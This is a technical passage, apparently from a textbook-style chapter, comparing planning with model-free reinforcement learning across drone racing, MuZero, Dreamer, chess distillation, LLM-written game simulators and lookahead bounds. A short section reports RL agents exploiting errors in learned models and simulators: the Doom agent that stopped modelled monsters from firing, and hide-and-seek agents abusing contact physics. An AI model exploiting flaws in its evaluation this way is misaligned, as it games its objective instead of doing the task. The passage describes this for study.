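In the first, they trained a policy to follow the same precomputed trajectory as the MPC tracker, with the same cost function. The policy followed it less closely than MPC did in both simulators, so reinforcement learning was worse at optimising the same objective. Both controllers matched the best lap time of 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator, and both failed in the realistic one.

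In the second experiment, Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning for both objectives and trained without random changes to thrust and drag. The policy trained to follow the trajectory failed in the realistic simulator, while the one trained on gate progress passed every gate. They conclude that reinforcement learning performed better because it "optimizes a better objective", which seems right for the controllers they tested.

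The planners' objective was worse because it split the task in two. Finding the fastest lap takes hours, so the planning stage computes a trajectory beforehand, and the tracker only has to stay near it. But the tracker's cost function doesn't account for the gates. If the drone drifts 20 centimetres off course, the penalty is the same whether it drifts towards the middle of the gate or towards the frame.

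The trajectory also has a timetable, which sets when the drone should reach each point. If a weak battery puts a drone flying at 20 metres a second a tenth of a second behind schedule, it is two metres behind its reference position, and the tracker may cut a corner to catch up. The fastest trajectory uses nearly all the thrust, leaving little for corrections. Contouring control has no timetable, which probably explains why it performed better in the realistic simulator, but it still follows a path based on a simplified model.

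The policy trained on gate progress has no reference path to return to, so if a gust pushes the drone sideways, it flies on from where it is. When Song and colleagues plotted this policy's value function near a gate, the values were high along good approaches and low beside the frame. The tracker's values depended only on distance from the reference path.

Training has another advantage when the model may be wrong. Developers can train a policy in thousands of slightly different simulators, with stronger or weaker batteries for example, without increasing the computation needed for each decision. To get the same protection against model errors, a planner would have to check its plans against several models every time it acted.

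### Could a planner use the same objective?

Song and colleagues didn't give the gate progress objective to a planner, because standard MPC solvers need smoother cost functions. The cross-entropy method could in principle handle this objective, since it only has to run the model forward and add up the rewards. The harder problem would be choosing each command in about a hundredth of a second. With a short lookahead, the planner would probably rush at the next gate and arrive badly placed for the one after. To avoid this, it would need to look further ahead within the same time limit or use a value function trained beforehand.

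A better-designed planner can still close much of the gap. Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) made three changes to contouring control in *MPCC++*. They confined the drone to an imaginary tunnel that is wide between gates and narrow at each gate, so the cost function no longer had to trade speed against the risk of a crash. They used flight data to correct the physics model. They also tuned the controller's settings automatically by trying different values and favouring those that gave faster laps.

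In simulation and on a physical drone, their planner flew about as fast as the best trained policy and never hit a gate. The planner's speed reflects all three changes, so it doesn't show how much the objective contributed. The automatic tuning also uses trial and error on the real goal, but it adjusts a handful of settings instead of a whole network. Still, the result shows that planning itself didn't hold back the controllers in the 2023 comparison.

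*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods by building an MPC planner into the policy and training the whole policy with reinforcement learning. The planner plans over the next few moments, and training on the task reward accounts for what comes later. The policy successfully flew a drone in simulation and in the real world.

Unequal preparation can also distort these comparisons. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) looked at earlier studies that compared trained policies with *geometric controllers*, which compute each command from a fixed formula and don't search. The policies had often trained on the exact task and objective used in the test, while people had tuned the geometric controllers by hand for an easier task, such as hovering. Some of the geometric controllers also lacked information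 about the path ahead.

Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences for a simulated drone with an arm, using the policy's reward to tune the geometric controller's eight settings. Most of the policy's lead disappeared. The policy recovered faster from disturbances, but the geometric controller was more accurate once the drone had settled. This is a good reason to be careful about any win over a hand-tuned controller, though it doesn't test planning.

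### Cars, cameras and legs

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) report that earlier trained policies had consistently been slower than the best classical controllers on physical cars, and they suspect the gap between simulation and reality was the cause. They trained their policy directly on a one-tenth-scale race car instead of in a simulator. The policy added small corrections to a conventional controller's steering and speed commands, and a safety filter took over when the car was about to leave the track at a bad angle.

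After 20 minutes of driving, lap times were up to 11.5% shorter than the previous best. A policy that learned without the conventional controller needed three times as long and ended up slightly slower. Model-free learning can evidently work without a simulator if it starts from a competent controller and its mistakes don't wreck the machine. For policies trained in simulation, though, earlier results on cars indicate that success depends on the simulator's accuracy.

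Racing drones no longer need motion capture to compete with people. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone trained in simulation with the help of some real flight data. Swift won several races against human champions using only onboard sensors. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), a drone with a single cheap camera has since won at champion level in an outside competition. *SkyDreamer* points out that both systems are pipelines of separate modules. The policy in such a system replaces the planner and tracker, while other software works out where the drone is.

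Recent work on legged robots often uses both methods. A planner for a walking robot must choose which feet touch the ground and when, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion*, Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to make those choices and left the detailed movements to MPC. The policy then worked on a 120-kilogram robot with wheels and legs, without randomised physics in training or further training on the robot.

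One reason to keep using a planner is that policies are hard to redirect. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes model-free walking policies as closely tied to the reward they were trained on, which makes it difficult to give them a new goal later. This is a long-standing argument for planning, and training the policy in a better simulator doesn't remove the difficulty.

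### Turning a planner into a policy

A network can learn from a planner's decisions instead of by trial and error, as Guo and colleagues' networks did in Atari. Both methods do the computation in advance. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues tested learning from a planner in *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021, presented at ICLR 2022). They used two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints and a small humanoid called OP3 with 20.

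The planners first used the exact simulator and the true reward, so their model had no errors. For each decision, a planner simulated 2,000 action sequences, each 30 steps long, with no value function at the end. The sequences came either from random noise or from a *proposal* network, which had learned sensible movements from a successful agent but didn't receive the current goal as input. The table shows the result of the better of two planning methods in each case.

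| | Ant, walk forward | OP3, walk forward | OP3, reach a target pose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful agent, for reference | about 1,580 | about 480 | about 730 |
| Planner with random sequences | 780 | 13 | 11 |
| Proposal network alone | 615 | 277 | 36 |
| Planner with proposal network | 1,291 | 187 | 178 |

With random sequences, the planner got about halfway on the ant and almost nowhere on OP3. Even a perfect model is little use if none of the 2,000 sequences is good, and OP3 has 20 joints, so random movements almost never produce a step. Good proposals usually helped a lot. But on OP3's forward walk, planning lowered the proposal network's score even with the exact simulator, possibly because the planner had a short lookahead and no value function.

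Byravan and colleagues then trained agents from scratch that chose about half of their actions by planning with a model they learned during training. They compared these agents with MPO, a model-free method. On the target-pose task, which has thousands of goals, planning sped up learning and raised scores. On simple walking, a well-tuned MPO agent did nearly as well without planning.

They could also remove the planner afterwards. When the policy was trained both on rewards and on imitating the planner's actions, it performed as well alone as with planning. Without the imitation, it did only about as well as the model-free agent on the target-pose task. The abstract says this distillation works "without any loss of performance", but the discussion qualifies this slightly, since the small benefit of planning on simple walking tasks shrank further once the policy had to act alone.

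### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried the same idea on chess. They had the Stockfish 16 engine estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, with 50 milliseconds for each move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The trained network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

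The network learned from a search engine's evaluations, so its strength is evidence for amortisation, not for model-free learning. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, aren't evidence for model-free learning either, because their networks also learned from searches. Ruoss and colleagues played these programs against one another with and without search.

| Program | Without search | With search |
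| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero (value network; 400 simulations) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (value network; 400 simulations) | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16 (50 ms for each legal move) | – | 2,711 |

The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search. Few of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. But it rated 412 Elo points below the Stockfish setting used to train it, so it would score about 9% of the points in a match between them. Larger networks did better, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether still larger ones would catch up.

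The network also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. When it rated several moves as certain to win, it had no plan to guide its choice, and could switch between winning approaches until it drew or even lost. In these positions, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to confirm the win and choose among the top moves, so the program had some help from search when it played online.

Stockfish used about 8,864 days of computing time to label the roughly 530 million positions in the network's training data. If each of the network's decisions replaces one search of the same length, the network has to choose more than 500 million moves, or play roughly 13 million games, to save as much computing time as the labeling alone used.

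## Learned models compared with given simulators

Stockfish searches using the rules of chess, and the racing drones trained in simulators that engineers had written. For many tasks nobody knows the rules or can write a simulator, but a program can learn a model from data. Designers can choose what a learned model has to predict, but the model takes experience to build and is reliable only in situations that resemble that experience.

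### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave MuZero a search much like AlphaZero's but removed the rules from inside it. Three neural networks, trained together, take their place:

- The *encoder*, h, turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The *dynamics function*, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
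- The *prediction function*, f, takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

To examine a knight move and one reply, MuZero encodes the board once, applies g to the knight move, applies g again to the reply, and uses f to evaluate the result. It never reconstructs the board after those moves.

To train, MuZero encodes a position from a real game and runs the dynamics function through the next five moves played. At each step, it learns to predict the real reward, the move probabilities that the search produced, and a value that matches the game's final result. In Atari, where games are long, the value target is instead the next few rewards plus a later value estimate. None of these targets requires the hidden state to describe the board.

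Many earlier learned models predicted whole observations, such as every pixel of the next Atari frame. Generating images throughout a search tree is too slow, and most pixels don't affect the score. A small bullet might decide the game but add almost nothing to the average pixel error. MuZero instead trains its network to predict the quantities that the search uses. This probably makes the model less flexible, because a hidden state trained for one reward may leave out information that a new goal depends on.

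During a search, AlphaZero uses the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses learned substitutes for all three, although it still gets the legal moves in the current position from the real game. Its search can continue past checkmate, so the network has to learn to keep predicting the same result from then on.

With 800 simulations per move for both programs, MuZero reached AlphaZero's Elo rating in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested longer searches in Go, and MuZero kept up with AlphaZero when both had ten seconds, even though it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. If errors in the learned model had built up quickly, MuZero should have fallen behind in the longer searches.

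A learned model can therefore be as useful as the exact rules, at least when data is plentiful. MuZero trained on about two billion positions sampled from games run on a perfect simulator, and no physical robot could collect that much experience. The board games also involve no chance, which suits MuZero's dynamics function because it predicts a single outcome for each action.

MuZero, which plans with a learned model, did well in Atari, where earlier planners with learned models had done badly. Using 50 simulations per search, it had a median score of 2,041% of a human tester's across 57 games. R2D2, the best previous model-free agent, had a median of 1,921% and used nearly twice as many frames. MuZero outscored R2D2 on 42 of the games. Longer searches helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because its model was less accurate in Atari.

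### Dreamer

MuZero searches its model before every move. Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and his colleagues first presented in 2019, uses a learned model only for background planning. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. It consists of a world model, a policy called the *actor* and a value function called the *critic*, and it trains all three while it gathers experience:

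1. The actor plays in the real environment, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program fits the world model to the stored experience.
3. Starting from stored situations, the actor and the world model generate imagined trajectories 16 steps long.
4. The critic learns to predict the total reward along these trajectories, using its own estimate for everything after the last step. The actor learns to favour actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

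In the real environment, the actor chooses each action without looking ahead.

DreamerV3's world model compresses each observation into a compact code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Unlike MuZero, it also reconstructs the observation from the code. Reconstruction lets the model learn before the agent has found any reward, but it can also waste capacity on visual details that don't matter to the task. Dreamer-CDP, a variant announced in Zenke Lab's *New paper* in 2026, drops reconstruction for that reason. According to the announcement, earlier attempts to drop it had consistently performed worse on hard benchmarks.

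Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 beat a well-tuned version of the model-free method PPO across a wide range of benchmarks covering more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations or a sequence of easier training tasks.

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) fitted its world model to 2,541 hours of recorded play. They trained a policy to imitate the recorded players, then improved it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model and trained only to imitate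 the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

Seven diamonds in 1,000 hours is a low rate, but no earlier agent had found one by learning only from recordings. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives a discount horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. It can complete a much longer task because its designers divided the task into stages and gave it a fixed sequence of prompts to follow.

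Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the learned model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But they call the model "far from a full clone of the game". Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

### How errors compound

A learned model usually predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the input for the next, so early mistakes affect everything after them. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that n steps are all correct is pⁿ.

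| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all correct | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Ten times fewer errors per step allow rollouts about ten times as long for the same chance of a perfect result.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. A wrong prediction can take the model into a situation unlike its training data, which makes the next error more likely. But many errors don't affect the decision, and a planner that replans from the real state after every action discards the errors in its earlier predictions.

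One remedy is to predict several steps in a single jump. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2018 model by William Whitney and Rob Fergus that predicts many steps into the future. A model that takes the current state and the next ten actions, and predicts the state ten steps later, needs only ten predictions to cover 100 steps. If each jump were 99% accurate, the forecast would be right 90% of the time, compared with 37% for 100 single-step predictions of the same accuracy. Assuming 99% accuracy for a jump is optimistic, because a jump is harder to learn than a single step. With ten possible actions per step, a ten-step jump has ten billion possible action sequences to cover.

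Developers can also train a one-step model on its own outputs, so that it learns to handle its own errors. MuZero's five-step training works similarly. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames when it generates a new one, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in those frames. Its network also predicts each clean frame directly instead of the usual indirect target. That change lowered a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video from 124 to 57.

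### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues worked out how much a policy's results in a learned model can differ from its results in the real environment. They prove that

true return ≥ return in the model − C

C = 2γr(εₘ + 2επ)/(1 − γ)² + 4rεπ/(1 − γ)

Here r is the largest possible reward, εₘ measures the model's error per step, and επ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. If a policy change improves the return in the model by more than C, it must also improve the true return.

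C can be too large for the guarantee to be useful, because the first term of C grows with the square of the discount horizon. With a largest reward of 1, a model error of 0.01, an unchanged policy and γ = 0.99, C = 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 198, but the highest possible return is only 100.

Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) avoids long rollouts. It starts from states the agent has visited in the real environment, runs the current policy in the learned model for a few steps from each, and trains a model-free algorithm on the results. If a task is 1,000 steps long and the model is 99% accurate per step, a full-length rollout will almost certainly contain an error. If the program instead makes 200 rollouts of five steps each, about 95% of them will be entirely correct. Short rollouts can still be used for long tasks because the real states already cover the later stages and the value function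 accounts for rewards beyond the rollout.

Taken literally, even Janner and colleagues' bound for short rollouts is best at a length of zero, which means not using the model at all. But they derived the bound by assuming that a model generalises very badly when the policy changes. In their experiments, models trained on more data also generalised better as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data. When they put the measured errors into the bound, it showed that short rollouts can be worthwhile. Their algorithm, MBPO, needed less data than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best model-free ones.

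Later work keeps the same basic design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual ratio as roughly 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one once the model is good enough. The real steps keep the policy grounded in the real environment. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed rollout length with one that depends on the model's uncertainty.

### When stored experience is enough

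An agent can also reuse its experience without fitting a model. *Experience replay* stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly, as DQN does. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) points out that a replay memory is in effect a perfect model of the steps it contains. A learned model used only to generate single steps from states the agent has already visited, to train an otherwise model-free learner, should do no better than the memory and may add errors.

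Rainbow, which learns from replayed experience, scored higher on Atari than a 2019 agent that learned from a model's predicted frames. Rainbow also used less experience and less computation.

MBPO also starts from visited states and feeds a model-free learner, which makes it look like a counterexample, but its rollouts use actions the current policy would choose and continue for several steps. A replay memory contains only actions that older policies chose. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* gives this difference as one reason model rollouts can speed up learning.

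The case for a learned model is stronger when the agent uses it to choose actions. An agent will often be in a state it has never seen before, where it has no stored experience to draw on but a model can still predict what each action would do. On a small grid with four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues found that searching deeper with a learned model reduced the number of steps the agent needed. Mistakes can also be less harmful when the model is used this way. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent walks there, finds a wall, and gets the data it needs to correct the model. An agent can safely learn from such mistakes in a grid world, but a drone may be destroyed when it hits the wall.

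Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested a backward model, which predicts the state and action that might have led to a known state. Errors in a forward model corrupt the value of a real state, whereas errors in a backward model mostly change the value of an imaginary state, which the agent may never visit. On the same grid, the agent learned faster with the backward model than with the forward one, although replay was slightly better than the backward model late in training.

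### Why optimisers find the mistakes

A model's average accuracy can be a poor guide to how it will perform, because a planner doesn't choose plans at random. Suppose a model scores 99% of plans correctly and wildly overrates the other 1%. A plan picked at random has a 1% chance of being overrated. A planner that compares 100 plans and takes the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of finding at least one overrated plan, and if it does, it will choose an overrated plan. With 1,000 plans, the chance is over 99.99%. Underrated plans don't balance this out, because the planner doesn't select them.

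More search therefore makes the problem worse when the model is wrong. Training a policy inside the model has the same effect, because training shifts the policy towards whatever behaviour earns high reward in the model.

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, using only a learned model of the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. In the model with the least randomness, it survived for an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When they made the model's predictions more random, the trick stopped working reliably. An agent trained in one of these more random models survived for an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

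Other defences make it harder for the policy to exploit the model's errors. MBPO trains several networks on different samples of the data and picks one at random for each prediction. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so a policy can't rely on one network's mistake. Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for moving too far from the behaviour of the recorded players, which keeps the policy in situations like those in the model's training data.

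People also make mistakes when they write simulators. In 2019, OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Some hiders learned to push ramps out of the arena, where the seekers couldn't use them, by exploiting a flaw in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Some seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. These agents learned by model-free training, so an agent can exploit a simulator's errors even if it doesn't use search.

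These moves were valid under the simulator's physics, and the agents correctly predicted what would happen, but the same moves would fail with a real ramp. A given simulator is exact only for the world it defines. That world is the whole task in chess, but it only approximates the world a robot works in. Similarly, the tracker could fly the precomputed drone trajectories in the simple simulator but not in the more realistic one.

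### Simulators written by language models

A language model can write the simulator as an ordinary program, which is a compromise between a given model and a learned one. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games. Gemini wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, and return the rewards. The system then turned every recorded move into a test and sent any failures back to Gemini for correction, until the code passed every test or the budget ran out. MCTS used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move.

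For games with hidden information, such as card games, Gemini also wrote a function that guesses the hidden state from what a player has seen. The table shows how well the code for these games performed on fresh test games.

| Game | Correct transitions | Correct guesses about hidden information | Language-model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
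| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |
| Quadranto (new game) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Hand of War (new game) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |

The planner beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, losing only at Hand of War. Gemini played directly from the same rules and records. The planner beat Gemini in all five games without hidden information, and was also competitive in those games with a planner that had the true game code. Four of the ten games were new, so Gemini couldn't have memorised code for them.

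Gin rummy was the hardest to program, probably because its scoring has many stages. (The paper's text gives a transition accuracy of 79%, slightly higher than the table's figure.) The planner still did well against Gemini in that game, but mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

Errors in code differ from errors in a neural network. A program with a missing rule can be exactly right for thousands of steps and then wrong every time the rule applies. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which aims to generate world models as code with smaller language models, notes that search can use the code immediately if its rules are correct. In Bargaining, Leduc poker and Hand of War, the code passed every test from the recorded games but still made mistakes on new ones.

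In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) shows how much one rare error in a simulator can weaken a planner. He added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent planners. A simulator without the rule passed its tests with 100% accuracy and was right about at least 98% of the states visited by a planner using it. That planner still scored 40.4% against one with the true rules, where an even match would have given 49.5%.

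If a rule affects a fraction q of random games, the chance that N random test games all miss it is (1 − q)ᴺ. For this tiebreak, a set of five games would miss it 88% of the time and a set of 100 about 8% of the time. Finding the error wasn't enough for the language model to fix it. The GPT-5 models that Aguilar Martín tested could program the rule when the instructions stated it, but didn't work it out from examples, even those he chose to show its effect.

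Aguilar Martín built a game with hidden information in which a faulty program passed 2,000 random test games and then lost every match. Replacing one of those 2,000 games with a game played by a competent planner was enough to reveal the fault. He designed the game to expose this weakness of random testing, and found no such gap between test results and play in small games with complete rules. The result is still a good reason to test a simulator in the situations where the planner will use it. *Mind-Studio* (2026) takes a step in this direction by comparing multi-step predictions, pixel by pixel, with the real Atari emulator.

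## When looking several steps ahead pays

Even with an exact simulator, what a planner gains from each extra step of lookahead depends mainly on how wrong its value function is.

### The lookahead bound

Suppose the model is exact and the value function is wrong by at most ε in any state. A planner that looks h steps ahead before every move then loses, compared with perfect play, at most

2γʰε/(1 − γ)

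The derivation starts with a lookahead of one step:

1. For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to γ times the estimated value of the next state. The error in that sum is at most γε.
2. The planner goes wrong when it underrates the best action and overrates another. Each error is at most γε, so the action it takes is at most 2γε worse than the best one.
3. It can make a mistake like this at every step. Discounting makes later mistakes count for less, so the total loss is at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2γε/(1 − γ).
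4. Looking h steps ahead has the same effect as running h − 1 rounds of value iteration on the value function and then looking one step ahead. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the final choice uses values that are wrong by at most γʰ⁻¹ε. Putting this in place of ε in the one-step bound gives 2γʰε/(1 − γ).

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on model predictive control, gives the one-step bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes deeper lookahead as extra rounds of value iteration. The table shows the bound for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, along with the number of leaves, or end points, in a full search tree with five actions and no randomness.

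| Lookahead depth h | Largest possible loss | Leaves to evaluate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.80 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 25 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | 0.24 | about 95 trillion |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 10, so a loss of 1.8 is substantial. Increasing the depth from 1 to 10 makes the bound 2.6 times smaller. A value function 2.6 times as accurate would give the same bound at depth 1, with five leaves instead of nearly ten million. With a perfect value function, ε is zero and a single step is enough. Lookahead makes up for a poor value function, but training a better one may be more efficient.

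Extra depth also helps more slowly when the discount horizon is long. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 19.8 at depth 1 and still 18.1 at depth 10. Halving the bound takes about 69 extra steps, compared with about 7 when γ = 0.9.

### A worst case, and how far off it can be

In the five-square grid, a small error in the value function can ruin a policy. With γ = 0.9, square 3 is worth 1 and square 1 is worth 0.81. Suppose the value function puts them at 0.9 and 0.91, an error of 0.1 each. From square 2, a one-step planner scores moving to square 3 at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and moving to square 1 at 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.819, so it moves to square 1. It then returns to square 2, because the other way is the dead end, and repeats these two moves forever, earning nothing when it could have earned 0.9.

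With two steps of lookahead, the planner finds the goal. Going down twice is worth 0.9, more than any alternative, so the planner now acts optimally. The actual loss falls from 0.9 to zero, while the bound falls only from 1.80 to 1.62.

According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long enough lookahead also gives an optimal policy in any problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, however bad the value function is. This works because the planner only has to rank the actions correctly. In the grid, the closest decision is in square 2, where the right move is better by 0.171. Errors of 0.1 in the value function can distort a one-step comparison by up to 0.18, which is enough to reverse it, but can distort a two-step comparison by at most 0.162. If the value function could be wrong by as much as 10, the planner would need to look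 46 steps ahead by the same calculation.

The bound assumes that the errors fall in the worst possible places at every step, and they usually don't. If a value function is exactly 0.1 too high for every state the planner compares, the ranking doesn't change and the errors do no harm. The bound also doesn't guarantee that each extra step will help. If the estimates are right near the current state and wrong further away, a deeper search can lead to a worse decision.

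When γ = 1, as in AlphaZero's games, the bound is useless because 1 − γ is zero. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) has a version for a single agent in a task of fixed length. The program computes values backwards from the end of the task in blocks of h steps, with an error of at most ε in each block, and the agent then acts on an h-step lookahead. The agent's loss is at most 2ε times the number of blocks. For a task of 100 steps and an error of 0.1, this bound is 20 with one-step blocks and 2 with ten-step blocks.

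With a learned model, prediction errors add to the loss. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) includes a term for these errors, which grows with planning depth because the errors compound. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) chooses the planning horizon separately for each state, based on how much error the model accumulates around that state.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* also divides by 1 − γʰ instead of 1 − γ, which makes lookahead look better. At depth 10 in the table, with an exact model, this would lower the bound from 0.70 to 0.11. The 1 − γʰ divisor suits a planner that carries out all ten steps before replanning. A planner that replans after every move can make a new mistake each time, so 0.70 is the safer figure.

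### Sampling the tree

The leaf counts in the table assume that each action has one possible result. If each action could lead to a million different states, even a two-step tree would have more than a trillion leaves. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a planner can ignore nearly all of them. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.)

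For each action, the planner draws C random next states from the simulator. It repeats this from each of those states down to a fixed depth, where it sets every value to zero. Then it works back up the tree, averaging over the C samples for each action and keeping the value of the best action. With k actions, the tree has (kC)ᵈᵉᵖᵗʰ leaves, so two actions, three samples per action and a depth of 4 give 6⁴ = 1,296 leaves. This number doesn't depend on how many states the task has, even if there are infinitely many.

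Sparse sampling therefore avoids value iteration's dependence on the number of states, but its cost grows exponentially with depth.

The settings used in the proof can make the planner impossible to run. Suppose there are two actions, rewards go up to 1, γ is 0.9, and the designers will accept a loss of 1 out of a possible 10. The proof then calls for a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action, which makes roughly 10⁸⁷⁰ leaves. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels can reduce the running time to about its square root, which is also far too long. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the running time needn't depend on the number of states.

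A cleverer planner can't entirely avoid the exponential growth of search with depth. Kearns and colleagues describe a task in which every state has two actions, each leading to a new state, and only one randomly chosen state at the bottom gives a reward. At a depth of 30, there are about a billion states at the bottom, and nothing along the way indicates which is right. Any planner that knows the task only through a simulator has to try a large share of them unless it has extra information about the task.

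A value function can estimate the rewards that lie beyond the planner's search depth. Kearns and colleagues point out that a planner can use these estimates at the leaves of its search tree instead of zeros. In a task without randomness, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, zeros can be wrong by as much as 10, and the planner must search to a depth of 51 before the lookahead bound guarantees a loss of at most 1. With estimates accurate to 0.1, a depth of 7 is enough. If there are two actions, the smaller tree has 128 leaves instead of about two quadrillion.

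### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

Designers can also shorten a planner's discount horizon by planning with a smaller γ than the one used to judge the result. With an exact model and unlimited computing, this can make the policy worse but never better. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that it can improve the policy when the planner has to estimate its model from data.

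In one experiment, researchers generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions, and judged every policy with a discount factor γ of 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 steps. For each problem they collected between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour, fitted a model to them, and solved the model exactly with different values of γ. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average always stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps.

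The explanation is overfitting. Five runs of ten steps give 50 observations for 20 combinations of state and action, each of which can lead to five different states. Estimates based on two or three observations are bound to be poor. A far-sighted planner chains many of these estimates together, and it may head for a distant reward that appears in the model only because of a fluke in the data.

Jiang and colleagues make this precise by counting the policies that, with the rewards fixed, are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities. When γ = 0, there is only one (barring ties), which takes the largest immediate reward, so errors in the estimated transitions can't affect it. When γ is close to 1, almost any policy could be optimal. For 10 states and two actions, the count is at least 256 out of 1,024. With so many candidates, random errors in the model can easily make a bad policy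 look best.

Their bound on the loss therefore has two parts. The loss from being short-sighted is at most the largest reward times the difference between the two discount horizons. The loss from relying on estimates grows with the square of the planner's discount horizon and with the number of candidate policies, and shrinks as data accumulates. The best horizon lies between the extremes. Designers can look for it by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and testing policies on the rest. In the experiments, cross-validation came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data.

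A horizon of three steps isn't a general recommendation. In a small problem where each action can lead to half the states, an agent rarely has to work towards anything far away, but in a maze it would.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect with an accurate simulator. They ran UCT, the tree search from the Atari experiments, on RockSample, a standard test in which a rover must find out which rocks are worth collecting. They gave UCT 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision and varied the search depth up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth always scored best, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories.

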